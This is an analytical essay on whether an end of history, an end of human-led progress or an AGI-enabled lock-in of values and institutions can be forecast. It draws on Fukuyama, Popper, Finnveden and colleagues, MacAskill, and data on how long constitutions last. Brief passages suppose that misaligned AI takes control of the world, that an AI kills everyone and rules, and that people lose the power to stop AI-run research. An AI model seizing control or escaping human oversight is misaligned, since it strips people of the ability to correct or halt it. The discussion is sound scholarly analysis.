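# The end of history, the end of human-led progress, and lock-in: can a permanent future be forecast?

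## The two forecasts and the meaning of lock-in

The end of history is the claim that some basic feature of human society, such as its form of government or its ruling values, has reached or will reach a final state. Events continue afterwards, but that feature no longer changes. Francis Fukuyama made the phrase famous in the late twentieth century, when he applied it to liberal democracy. Some philosophers and forecasters now make a much larger claim, that advanced technology could fix the course of civilisation for millions of years. A second forecast, the end of human-led progress, is that people will stop driving science, technology and social improvement. They might stop doing the decisive work, stop choosing the aims, or lose the power to halt and redirect the process.

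Either forecast could come true without the other. AI systems might take over nearly all research while voters go on replacing their governments every few years, and a human dynasty might in principle freeze a constitution using only human police and clerks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) links the two forecasts. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the main case that a permanent order is technically possible, and it defines AGI as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such machines could do all the work an institution needs to survive. Progress would then no longer require people, and the institution would no longer depend on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, does not seem important to the argument, and Finnveden and colleagues think that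 AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody had solved this problem when *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, but the paper assumes that somebody eventually will. If nobody does and AI systems keep becoming more capable, misaligned AI would probably end up controlling the world. Value drift is unintended change over time in the goals of a person, an institution or an AI system. Technological maturity is a hypothetical point at which civilisation has invented all major technologies, so that no new invention can upset the existing order, though the idea may not be coherent.

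Most people who write about lock-in are longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter a great deal morally. They care about civilisation's trajectory, its course over the very long run, which includes how good it is as well as how long it lasts. The standard objection is that these effects wash out. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) defines an action's effects as having washed out by a certain time if the action makes no predictable difference, or a negligible one, to the value of anything later. Many who accept the objection make one exception, for human extinction. If lock-in is possible, extinction is not the only exception, which is why the definition of lock-in matters so much.

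### Five pictures of the far future

Life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions. Finnveden and colleagues list five views of what might happen in that time:

- Certain extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years.
- Evolution to maximal fitness: under Darwinian pressure, intelligent life will spread through the stars and rapidly evolve to reproduce as effectively as possible.
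- Moral convergence: reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to some specific higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- Permanent unpredictability: there will never be a time at which anyone could predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.
- Contingent stability: it is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so the outcome depends on what happens early on.

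Extinction, evolution and convergence all imply that the broad outcome is already determined, while permanent unpredictability implies that it never will be. Finnveden and colleagues defend contingent stability, the view that the outcome is undetermined now but could become determined fairly soon. They argue mainly that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for a very long time, and they say little about whether anyone would want to. They accept that even if many stable outcomes are possible, the world could still tend strongly towards extinction, evolution or convergence, but they consider permanent unpredictability unlikely.

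An argument for lock-in mainly has to rule out two of these pictures, permanent unpredictability and evolution to maximal fitness. If the choices of intelligent beings stay unpredictable forever, nothing ever settles. If selection decides everything, the outcome does settle, but early choices don't affect it, because any value that leaves its holders with fewer offspring or resources eventually loses out. Extinction is less of a problem for the argument, since one can discuss what survivors could do without knowing the odds of survival. On moral convergence, Finnveden and colleagues concede that if every philosophically ambitious institution would eventually arrive at much the same conduct, their claim that many different value systems could be stable fails for those institutions. The claim would still hold for an institution that refused to do the philosophy. It would be much harder for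 an institution to escape selection by refusing to compete, unless it had no competitors.

### The definitions

Economists were the first to use the term "lock-in", in a more modest sense. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) summarise that usage as a technology becoming so widely used for some purpose that changing to another path is extremely difficult. Their mild example is the QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878 and still the standard. This usage doesn't imply that the path is bad. They connect lock-in with "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has at the time. A keyboard layout probably falls short of that, since a determined government could replace it at some expense. They give nuclear weapons as a stronger example, because people cannot unlearn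 how to make them.

The literature on the far future extended the idea of irreversibility to civilisation as a whole. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes of key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change", and he sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a one-line entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

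Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's phrase "impossible to change" because it leaves open who is unable to make the change. Suppose someone builds an AI system to enforce a constitution and designs it never to want the constitution amended. The system would be physically able to change the constitution but never would. Whether change is impossible then depends on whether the system's preferences count as an obstacle or a choice, and there is no obvious way to decide.

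Another approach starts from the concentration of power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A tyranny could qualify, but so could a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that worked almost unnoticed in the background, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues use a similar concept, the dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power.

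A singleton is a lock-in only if its values do not change, though writers sometimes conflate the two. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, and a world republic whose voters kept changing their minds would still be a singleton. The physicist Jess Riedel added the condition of unchanging values in informal notes before he co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*).

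By 2022 he and his co-authors had dropped the requirement of a single ruler. Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain after it, with far fewer possibilities left that have more than a trivial probability. The feature does not have to exist yet, and it can be locked in even if people are still able to change it. In a special case, global value lock-in, powerful actors could at first have ended up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to leave it.

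The definition of lock-in depends on whose uncertainty is meant. If it were the uncertainty of people alive today, discovering where the world was heading would count as a lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues therefore use an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and who still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as random. One can then be 50% confident that an institution is very stable, which is different from thinking that it has a 50% chance of lasting. But nobody alive has access to that observer, so nobody could directly confirm that a lock-in had happened. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains willing to reconsider.

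MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he mostly stops using the term. "Lock-in" suggests that there is no way out, and it caused a lot of confusion when he was drafting. He replaces it with "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions. The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. Lock-in is then a large amount of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold.

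The definitions also differ on how long lock-in must last. Finnveden and colleagues count a global value lock-in that eventually ends if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky uses a scale of billions of years for stable societies, and concedes that this is one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century. MacAskill measures duration relative to the lifespan of civilisation, so a thousand-year regime could count if civilisation were short-lived but would not if civilisation lasted a billion years.

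### Three test cases

The differences are clearest in three cases. In the first, a world dictator could change course at any time but never will. In the second, two countries compete for lasting dominance, and the winner's system of government will keep changing whichever country wins. The third is human extinction.

| Definition | The dictator | The two hegemons | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to change (Ord) | Unclear: he can change things, his subjects cannot | No, unless some key feature is beyond anyone's reach | Yes |
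| Singleton with stable values | Yes | No | No |
| Large fall in uncertainty (Finnveden and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the result rules out many long-run outcomes | Yes |
| Persistent path-dependence (MacAskill) | Yes | Yes, if the result changes the future's expected value | Yes, if it was avoidable |

The dictator is the most damaging case for definitions of lock-in as "impossible to change". MacAskill regards rulers who could change their society but simply don't as among the central examples of what people mean by lock-in, so a definition that leaves it unclear whether they count fails to capture that meaning. He would also count a dictator's rise to power as lock-in even if there were some chance of a later change of heart, because a dictator is likely to want to entrench himself and faces no pressure to hear opposing views.

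The example of the two hegemons also comes from MacAskill, who imagines either the United States or China achieving dominance after the arrival of aligned superintelligence. The definitions give different results for this case, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that the long-run future will be either good or bad, that each country is equally likely to win, and that the chance of a good future is 60% if one wins and 40% if the other does. Before the contest, the chance of a good future is 50%. Afterwards it is 60% or 40%, so both a good and a bad future remain possible. Entropy, the usual mathematical measure of uncertainty, falls only from 1 bit to about 0.97, which means that hardly anything about the goodness of the future is locked in. But the expected value has moved by ten percentage points, and if that shift lasts, it is persistent path-dependence. The result also depends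 on which feature of the future is considered, since uncertainty about which country will dominate may disappear altogether.

Uncertainty about a feature of the world can also collapse without changing the value of the future, as it would if the world settled forever on one of two equally good official languages. MacAskill's third condition excludes this trivial kind of lock-in.

The singleton definition fails as a general account of lock-in because it excludes extinction, which leaves a dead planet with no decision-making agency. (If an AI system killed everyone and then ruled in their place, that system could be a singleton, but the lock-in would come from its rule, not from the extinction.) The other definitions all cover extinction, and Finnveden and colleagues use it as their first example. MacAskill agrees that extinction has lasting effects but thinks it is less special than longtermists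 usually suppose. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are roughly even, the region stays empty about a quarter of the time, which fits his illustrative figure that preventing extinction may be worth 75% less than it first appears. That figure assumes the replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants. His guesses about other species and aliens are very uncertain, but even with different numbers, extinction would mostly change who occupies the future, which makes it look more like the contest between the hegemons.

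Of the four definitions, the fall-in-uncertainty one seems the most useful for judging forecasts. It covers the dictator and extinction without requiring agreement on who is able to do what, and it separates whether the future has become predictable from whether it has become better or worse. Persistent path-dependence is more useful for deciding what to do, since an action can be worth taking long before it settles anything.

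### What might be locked in

A claim that "the future" could be locked in is incomplete unless it specifies which feature of the future would stay fixed. In a narrow case, a particular person or group stays in power. This would not necessarily fix much else about the future, because someone who rules for a million years may want quite different things by the end.

An institution can last while everyone in it changes, and it can be stable against some sources of change but open to others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A constitution that nobody could overthrow but voters could still amend would lock in a procedure for making laws while leaving the laws open to change. Forecasts of permanent tyranny and hopes of permanent democracy rely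 on much the same kind of stability.

Values can persist without any fixed ruler or institution, and MacAskill thinks their persistence matters much more than that of any individual or regime. He includes values that specify how they should themselves be revised. Under a global value lock-in, governments could rise and fall for a million years, as long as every powerful actor drew its aims from the same small set. Lock-in might also happen gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes society stable in other respects, then reflects for hundreds of years, and becomes steadily less likely to depart from the values it has come to hold.

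In the loosest form of lock-in, the range of possible states shrinks permanently, but no single state persists. A society might swing between boom and collapse forever, for example. Finnveden and colleagues describe a case in which nobody rules. Many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, and from then on no one can ever coordinate the whole of civilisation again, though each group's values and government could go on changing.

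## Conceptual arguments on whether an end of history can be forecast

The best-known forecast of an end of history concerns ideals of government. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell, Fukuyama (1989) suggested in *End of History* that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of human government. In his view, nobody could still offer a political ideal that credibly improved on liberal democracy. He also believed that ideals govern the material world in the long run, so he expected institutions to follow eventually.

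The thesis allows for a great deal of history in the ordinary sense. Fukuyama expected terrorism and wars of national liberation to continue, and thought ethnic violence might increase. He did not expect the Soviet Union or China to become liberal democracies any time soon. His thesis required only that such countries stop claiming to represent a different and higher form of society. He also counted an ideology as a rival only if important political forces backed it, so the "strange thoughts" of people in Albania or Burkina Faso mattered little to him.

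Fukuyama took this sense of "history" from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), who saw it as a process with a direction. In Hegel's account, people in each period hold ideas about how to live, contradictions in those ideas lead to conflict, and the conflict produces new ideas and institutions. He believed this process would end in a final, rational form of society and state. Marx agreed that history had a direction, but he thought that material forces drove it and that it would end in communism. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught an influential seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at the Battle of Jena. Kojève thought that nobody could improve on the principles of the French Revolution, and that all later politics, including wars and revolutions, was a matter of spreading them.

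Kojève also had a reason why the process should stop there, which Fukuyama explained to Mounk in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*. People want others to recognise their dignity, and they will risk their lives for it. A society of masters and slaves satisfies neither group, because the slave receives no recognition and the master receives it only from someone he considers less than human. Equal citizenship should solve the problem, because all citizens recognise one another as equals. If the desire for recognition drives political change and liberal democracy satisfies that desire, nothing is left to drive further change.

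Fukuyama's book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) combined this with an economic argument. Scientific knowledge accumulates, technology raises living standards, and richer societies tend to develop an educated middle class that demands a say in government. The "last man" is Nietzsche's term for a comfortable person with nothing left to strive for, and Fukuyama worried that many people would find such a life intolerable. His 1989 essay ended by suggesting that centuries of boredom might "get history started once again".

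In the essay, Fukuyama argues by elimination. He claims that fascism had lost its appeal, communism had failed, political Islam attracted few non-Muslims, and most nationalist movements had no programme beyond independence. Even if he was right, he had shown only that liberal democracy had no serious rival in 1989, and he conceded that he could not rule out new ideologies. To conclude that no rival would ever emerge, he needed the Hegelian argument that liberal democracy satisfies what people fundamentally want. But he admitted in the essay that he had neither the space nor the ability to defend Hegel's philosophy in depth.

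### Objections and the record since 1989

Samuel Huntington, Fukuyama's former teacher, argued that liberal democracy is a by-product of western European Christian culture and will never take root outside it. In *After the "end of history"*, an afterword to a 2006 edition of the book, Fukuyama accepts this account of democracy's origins but replies that the scientific method also arose in early modern Europe and now works for anyone. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a constitution, unlike a vaccine, works only if people accept it. Democracy in Japan, South Korea and Indonesia is better evidence, at least against Huntington's claim that it will never take root elsewhere.

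A more serious difficulty is that, on Fukuyama's own account, ideologies survive or fail according to their material success. He thought fascism lost its appeal because it led to defeat, and that moral revulsion had little to do with it. By the same reasoning, an illiberal system that outperformed the democracies for long enough could become attractive. He seems to accept this. Newsbomb's *Από το τέλος της ιστορίας στον τελευταίο άνθρωπο* reports that, in a 2026 interview with the Guardian, he said he would admit he was wrong if China's authoritarian model proved more successful than liberal democracy. So evidence could refute the thesis, but only through a comparison that might take generations.

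Fukuyama also relies on a short period. He wrote that the basic principles of political organisation had hardly advanced since 1806, but two centuries without a better political idea don't tell us much about the next two thousand years. Robin Fox, a social theorist at Rutgers University, objected that the theory covers only a few thousand years, arbitrarily isolated from millions of years of human history, as The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* reports.

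Since 1989 democracy has spread and then retreated. In Berliner Morgenpost's *„Trump ist eindeutig autoritär“*, Fukuyama says the number of democracies rose from about 35 to more than 100, but democracy has been in retreat since about 2008. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate their countries' political systems, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority.

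Such counts can't directly refute a claim about ideals. A coup shows that some officers wanted power and were able to take it, but it is little evidence that anyone has found a better principle of government. The counts still matter because Fukuyama also claimed that ideals win out in practice in the long run, and each decade of retreat makes that somewhat less plausible. Some of his narrower judgements have already fared badly. He wrote in 1989 that Hitler's defeat had thoroughly discredited territorial aggrandisement, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine (though he did warn that ultranationalism in Russia had not run its course). What governments profess would be better evidence about ideals. Autocrats who hold sham elections still acknowledge the democratic principle. If they instead openly defended one-party rule as superior, and persuaded foreigners to copy it, they would be the kind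 of rival that Fukuyama said no longer existed.

Fukuyama's position has become weaker over time. In 2006 he described his view of history as only "weakly deterministic", and he explained to Mounk that "end" refers to the direction of history. In September 2026 he told the British magazine Prospect that the end of history may be cyclical. Belief in liberalism is strongest among people who have lived without it, and young Poles, for example, have no memory of dictatorship. Societies may therefore have to try illiberal government, learn how bad it is, and return to liberalism. This would still limit the possible futures, but unlike in his 1989 forecast, no single form of government would be final.

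### Science as the exception

Fukuyama thinks that nearly all of his critics missed the real flaw in his thesis. He argued that science drives the historical process and has no end, so history can't end either. He made this argument in "Second Thoughts", written for the tenth anniversary of his original essay, and in a shorter article, The Independent's *The end of history?* (1999). He expected that biotechnology would soon allow people to alter human nature and that a "post-human history" would begin, an idea he developed in his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Christianity Today's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) noted that he still saw the world converging on liberal democracy, with science as the unpredictable factor.

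This amendment contains two arguments. Fukuyama had judged liberal democracy by how well it satisfies human nature, so if people change human nature, another system might satisfy it better. The biologist E. O. Wilson doubted that people would change human nature that much, because he expected moral objections to keep them from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancements. But Fukuyama also argues that technology of any kind affects which governments are viable, and Wilson's reply doesn't address that argument. Fukuyama told Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that this broader claim was the one he had intended. He said that political forms will keep changing as long as technology does. Heavy industry, for instance, tended to concentrate power, while people expected the internet to disperse it.

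His record shows how hard such effects are to predict. In 1999 he thought the spread of information technology was "profoundly democratising". He now thinks the internet has destroyed the shared facts that democracies need.

Fukuyama expects AI to have huge consequences but is reluctant to say what they will be, and compares predicting them to asking Thomas Edison to foresee a century of uses for electricity. He doubts that a superintelligence could work out a better political order by reasoning alone, since political judgement depends on local context and political systems develop by trial and error. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an October 2025 column, he argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds back economic growth. For example, engineers already know what a good city water system looks like, but cities fail to build one because residents won't pay more, unions fear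 for jobs, and armed gangs profit from reselling water.

Fukuyama is more worried about how much authority people will give machines. He told Walker that people will probably let machines make life-and-death decisions at some point, and the summary of his podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* predicts that "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines". This is in tension with the column, because human obstruction can limit what AI does only as long as people keep the authority to obstruct.

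Fukuyama's remarks on life extension undermine his claim that continuing technological change rules out political stasis. He told Walker that there would never be social change without generational turnover, and that Castro and Franco had already stayed in power too long. He thinks society would find it very hard to advance if a whole generation stopped dying. Life extension would then be a new technology that slows political change. Whether continuing science keeps politics changing must therefore depend on which technologies arrive and who controls them.

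### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his name for the belief that social science should discover the laws or patterns of history and use them to predict its course. In outline, he argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
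2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history. The second premise rests on the logical point that anyone who predicts the full content of a discovery has already made it. For example, anyone who could have stated the theory of relativity exactly in 1800 would have discovered it then. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because its prediction would always come too late.

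The step to the third line rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, as Popper acknowledged. He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Some outcomes can also be predicted even when the events that disturb them cannot. Nobody can predict next winter's weather day by day, but one can predict that a room with a thermostat will stay between 19 and 21 degrees, because the thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. This prediction doesn't require knowing when the cold spells will come, as long as the heater is strong enough to cope with them.

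If some agency reliably detects and reverses every departure from a constitution, someone might similarly forecast that the constitution will last ten thousand years without knowing what anyone will discover in that time. Popper's argument therefore allows a forecast that one variable will stop changing because someone holds it fixed, but rules out forecasts that depend on the content of future discoveries. Fukuyama's thesis in its strict form is such a forecast, since a superior political ideal would itself be a discovery.

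But even a fixed constitution is hard to forecast, because new discoveries could threaten it and nobody knows in advance how severely. Anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why no discovery will ever defeat the agency that enforces the constitution, without being able to list the discoveries. One possible explanation is that the agency could stop all research, control all of it, or survive until nothing important remains to discover.

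Popper also warned against confusing trends with laws. A population may grow for centuries and then stop, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Fukuyama's economic argument relies on such a trend. In 2006 he said that a country with income above roughly $6,000 per person is likely to have a property-owning middle class and an educated public. If a country could become rich without needing educated workers, there would be less reason to expect democracy to follow.

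### Static societies and technological maturity

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes static societies, which change too slowly for their members to notice, from dynamic ones. Ideas survive in a dynamic society by standing up to criticism, and in a static society by disabling people's ability to criticise them, for example through taboo or fear of authority. He thinks static societies look stable but are fragile, because every society eventually meets a problem it didn't foresee, such as a new disease or a stronger enemy, and a society that has suppressed new ideas can't find a solution in time.

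If Deutsch is right, a ruler who froze everything would shorten the regime's life. A more careful ruler might freeze only the society's values and let research on medicine and defence continue. Deutsch would probably deny that this could work for long. He holds that discovery depends on a tradition of criticism, and that any mind capable of open-ended discovery, human or artificial, could also come to question its own goals. Finnveden and colleagues disagree on this central point, and think that a highly capable AI system could go on pursuing almost any goal its makers gave it. Human history offers only weak evidence either way. Soviet scientists did excellent physics and mathematics under an ideology they could not openly criticise, but the same system ruined Soviet genetics, and the state collapsed after about seventy years.

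Discovery could also end by itself. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that civilisation could reach technological maturity, which would remove one source of upheaval. Deutsch maintains that knowledge can grow without limit, because every solution raises new problems. Both could be right, because knowledge differs from physical capability. Discoveries could keep adding to capability without ever pushing it past a limit, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on grows with every term but never exceeds 1. Mathematicians could also go on proving new theorems forever even if no spacecraft ever travelled faster than light. Technological maturity is a coherent idea if it means that further discoveries add almost nothing to what anyone can physically do.

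It would be very hard to know that a civilisation had reached this point. Being sure that no major technology remained would require knowing what was left to discover, which Popper's second premise rules out. A long period without breakthroughs would be some evidence, but people have misread such signs before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the grand underlying principles of physics were already established. Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. MacAskill also makes a weaker claim, that technological change would slow down as researchers explored more of the possible inventions. This is easier to believe, but even rare upheavals would accumulate over a million years unless they kept getting rarer.

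Technological maturity is also the wrong condition for some forecasts. A new religion or political doctrine could bring down a regime without adding to anyone's physical capabilities, so ideals of government would be final only if people ran out of new persuasive ideas as well as inventions. A regime could survive without full technological maturity, as long as no opponent ever discovered something the regime couldn't counter. Its survival would then depend less on the limits of knowledge than on who has that knowledge.

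### Forecasts that people hear

A published forecast can change what it predicts. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that helped bring about the events it foretold. Fukuyama told Dalmia, in *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*, that pessimism about democracy can be self-fulfilling, since people who don't believe in its future won't vote or support its institutions. He similarly told Prospect that nobody mobilises against a movement whose victory seems inevitable. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, if people who hear that a permanent dictatorship is likely take steps to stop it.

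This doesn't make accurate public forecasts impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 40% if nobody worries about it, and that every ten points in the published forecast lead people to take precautions that lower the chance by six points. A published forecast of 40% would be wrong, because the precautions would lower the true chance to 16%. A forecast of 25% would be right, because they would lower it by 15 points, to 25%. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that there is always an election forecast that remains accurate after voters react to it, provided that their reactions vary continuously with the published figure.

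But there may be more than one such forecast. If confidence in democracy helps to sustain it, then "democracy will probably survive" and "democracy will probably collapse" could each be accurate if enough people believed it. A forecaster could not choose between them without knowing which one people would believe, even if they knew everything else about the world.

The Oedipus effect, in which a forecast influences the event it predicts, is strongest while people can still affect the outcome. If a ruler could defeat any uprising, a published forecast of how long his regime would last would do little to shorten it. Forecasts about whether a lock-in will happen are therefore more vulnerable to the effect than forecasts about how long an established one would last.

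### Convergence and fixation

Values might stop changing because people consider the alternatives and keep reaching the same conclusion, or because something prevents change. Fukuyama's thesis is about the first possibility. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes several ways people might fix values in place. A religious zealot who could edit his own mind might make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his view. Rulers who could design the next generation could make sure that it approved of them, and would hardly need surveillance because nobody would want to rebel.

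A contented and unchanging society could have values that people reached through reflection or values that those in power fixed, and an outside observer could tell which only when something disturbed the society. If values converge through reflection, separate groups with different starting points should come to similar views, and a society that strays should come back by learning from experience. Fixed values would depend on who was in power when they were fixed, and there would be no reason to expect a similar society elsewhere to hold the same ones. By this standard, Fukuyama's suggestion that societies try illiberal government and then return is a convergence claim, provided they are not forced to return.

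In an intermediate case, people might go on reflecting forever, but by a method they chose early on. MacAskill gives the example of someone who decides to obey a favourite religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey them. Two people who did this with different teachers could reflect sincerely for a million years and still disagree.

Popper's argument is a bigger problem for forecasts of convergence than for forecasts of lock-in. To predict where free reflection will lead, a forecaster has to know what arguments people will discover, or have some independent reason to think all good arguments lead to the same place. Predicting that fixed values will stay fixed only requires knowing that the mechanism for keeping them fixed works and that nobody will break it. A forecaster could therefore have better grounds for predicting that a dictator's values will last than for predicting that free people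 will continue to agree.

Governments might also manufacture apparent convergence. Fukuyama told Walker that labour camps and propaganda had failed to make people compliant because human nature resisted them, but that future tools may be much more powerful. A government that altered its citizens until they all endorsed it could then cite their agreement as proof that its values were correct.

### A test for forecasts of permanence

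These difficulties suggest that a forecast of permanence is well formed only if it specifies five things:

- Variable: which feature of the world will stop changing.
- Bounds: how much that feature can vary and still count as unchanged.
- Duration: how long it will stay within those bounds.
- Exclusions: which events would release the forecaster from the prediction.
- Probability: how likely the forecast is to come true if none of the excluded events happens.

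A forecast that holds "barring anything that would change it" can never be wrong, so it predicts nothing. A forecast that excludes something almost certain to happen predicts almost nothing. Readers should also be able to tell whether an excluded event has occurred without first checking whether the forecast failed.

Fukuyama's thesis doesn't pass this test. The variable is sometimes the existence of a rival ideal, sometimes the spread of democracy and sometimes the direction of history. The bounds are wide, since he counted Japan as a success for liberalism while doubting that the factional manoeuvring in its ruling party had much to do with democracy. He speaks of a "final" form of government but also of boredom that might restart history within centuries, and he gives no probability. Since 1999 he has in effect made the thesis conditional on an end to scientific progress. Science is almost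 certain to continue, so the amended thesis, taken literally, predicts almost nothing.

A forecast of the end of history could be made testable by narrowing it. For example, someone might forecast with 60% probability that, until 2100 and barring nuclear war or AGI, no large state will both openly reject equal citizenship as a principle and inspire major movements abroad to follow its example. Historians could check this forecast, but it would no longer be a claim about the end of history.

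The end of human-led progress is really three forecasts, which need different variables and different evidence:

| | Who does the work | Who sets the aims | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Share of research that needs human labour | Whose choices determine what research is for | Whether people could halt or redirect research |
| Possible bounds | People do less than 1% of the work | People no longer make or overrule the main choices | No government or alliance could halt it within a year |
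| Possible exclusion | A worldwide ban on AI research | A treaty that reserves these choices for people | A war that destroys most computing hardware |
| How to check | Measure who completes the tasks | Trace decisions and see who prevails in disagreements | Test shutdown procedures, or infer from smaller cases |

Doing research, directing it and being able to stop it don't always go together. The owner of a laboratory might do none of the research but choose every project and be able to close the building. People still did most of the world's research in the twentieth century, but no single government could have stopped all of it. Anyone forecasting that people will lose the ability to stop progress therefore has to specify which people, how quickly they can stop it now, and what they would lose by doing so.

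Popper's argument affects the forecast about work less than one might expect. One can predict that machines will do most research without predicting what they will find. The prediction requires that engineers discover how to build such machines, but one can make it without knowing the method. For decades engineers successfully predicted the number of transistors on a computer chip without knowing how manufacturers would achieve it. Popper would have pointed out that this was a trend and could stop.

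Aims are harder to assess, because formal authority can outlast real influence. A committee that approves every research plan its AI adviser proposes still sets the aims on paper. To know whether it sets them in practice, one would have to see what happens when the two disagree. Fukuyama pointed out to Walker that people already let computers process information and report on the state of the world, but he expects much sharper problems when machines make the decisions.

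People could also lose the ability to stop the process without anyone taking it from them. Fukuyama's memoir, as Prospect describes it, dwells on people who can't read a paper map when their satellite navigation fails. A society that had forgotten how to run its hospitals and power stations without AI might keep the legal right to switch the systems off but be unable to survive without them. Of the three forecasts, this one is the most closely connected to lock-in, because as long as people can still stop the process without intolerable harm, they can take back the work and the choice of aims, even after leaving both to machines for centuries.

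## The historical record of how long orders have lasted

A written constitution is a modest attempt at lock-in, since it sets out how power should work and is usually harder to change than ordinary law. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the 792 constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. The study used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to patients. It counts a constitution still in force as having lasted at least its current age, rather than leaving it out or treating it as having ended.

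On this estimate, half of all constitutions end within 18 years, and about 7% last less than two. The paper gives both 19% and 25% as the share that survive to 50 years. The mean lifespan is 32 years in western Europe but only 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. There is no sign that constitutions are lasting longer. The mean was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since, though the mix of countries also changed. Even very old constitutions can end, as Sweden's did when it was replaced in 1974 after 165 years.

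If constitutions gradually became locked in, their yearly risk of ending should fall towards zero as they aged. The 2007 paper found that the risk peaked at around age ten and again at around thirty-five, and that constitutions showed little sign of settling before fifty. A 2009 book by the same three scholars, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years, though the publisher's description says nine, apparently a misprint. In a passage quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the risk has a single peak of about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by fifty. These figures don't quite fit the median, because if the risk never exceeded 27 in 1,000, about 60% of constitutions would reach nineteen, rather than half.

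Even if the fall in risk is real, it may not mean that individual constitutions get stronger. Suppose that each constitution's risk of ending stays constant, at 4% a year for half of them and 1% for the other half. The average risk among new constitutions is 2.5%, but among those still in force after fifty years it is about 1.5%, because most of the fragile ones have ended.

Replacing a constitution can also change much less than it seems to. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 attributes and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so a good deal of the content carries over. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 but, by their account, remained consistently authoritarian. In Chile, by contrast, General Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlived his dictatorship, though with large amendments.

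In one statistical model, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, against 13% for one that was hard to amend. Bolivia's 1828 constitution prohibited amendment for ten years, and the country replaced it in 1831. A constitution may therefore have lasted because its content could change, so its long life is weak evidence that anyone can prevent such change.

### Empires, states and emperors

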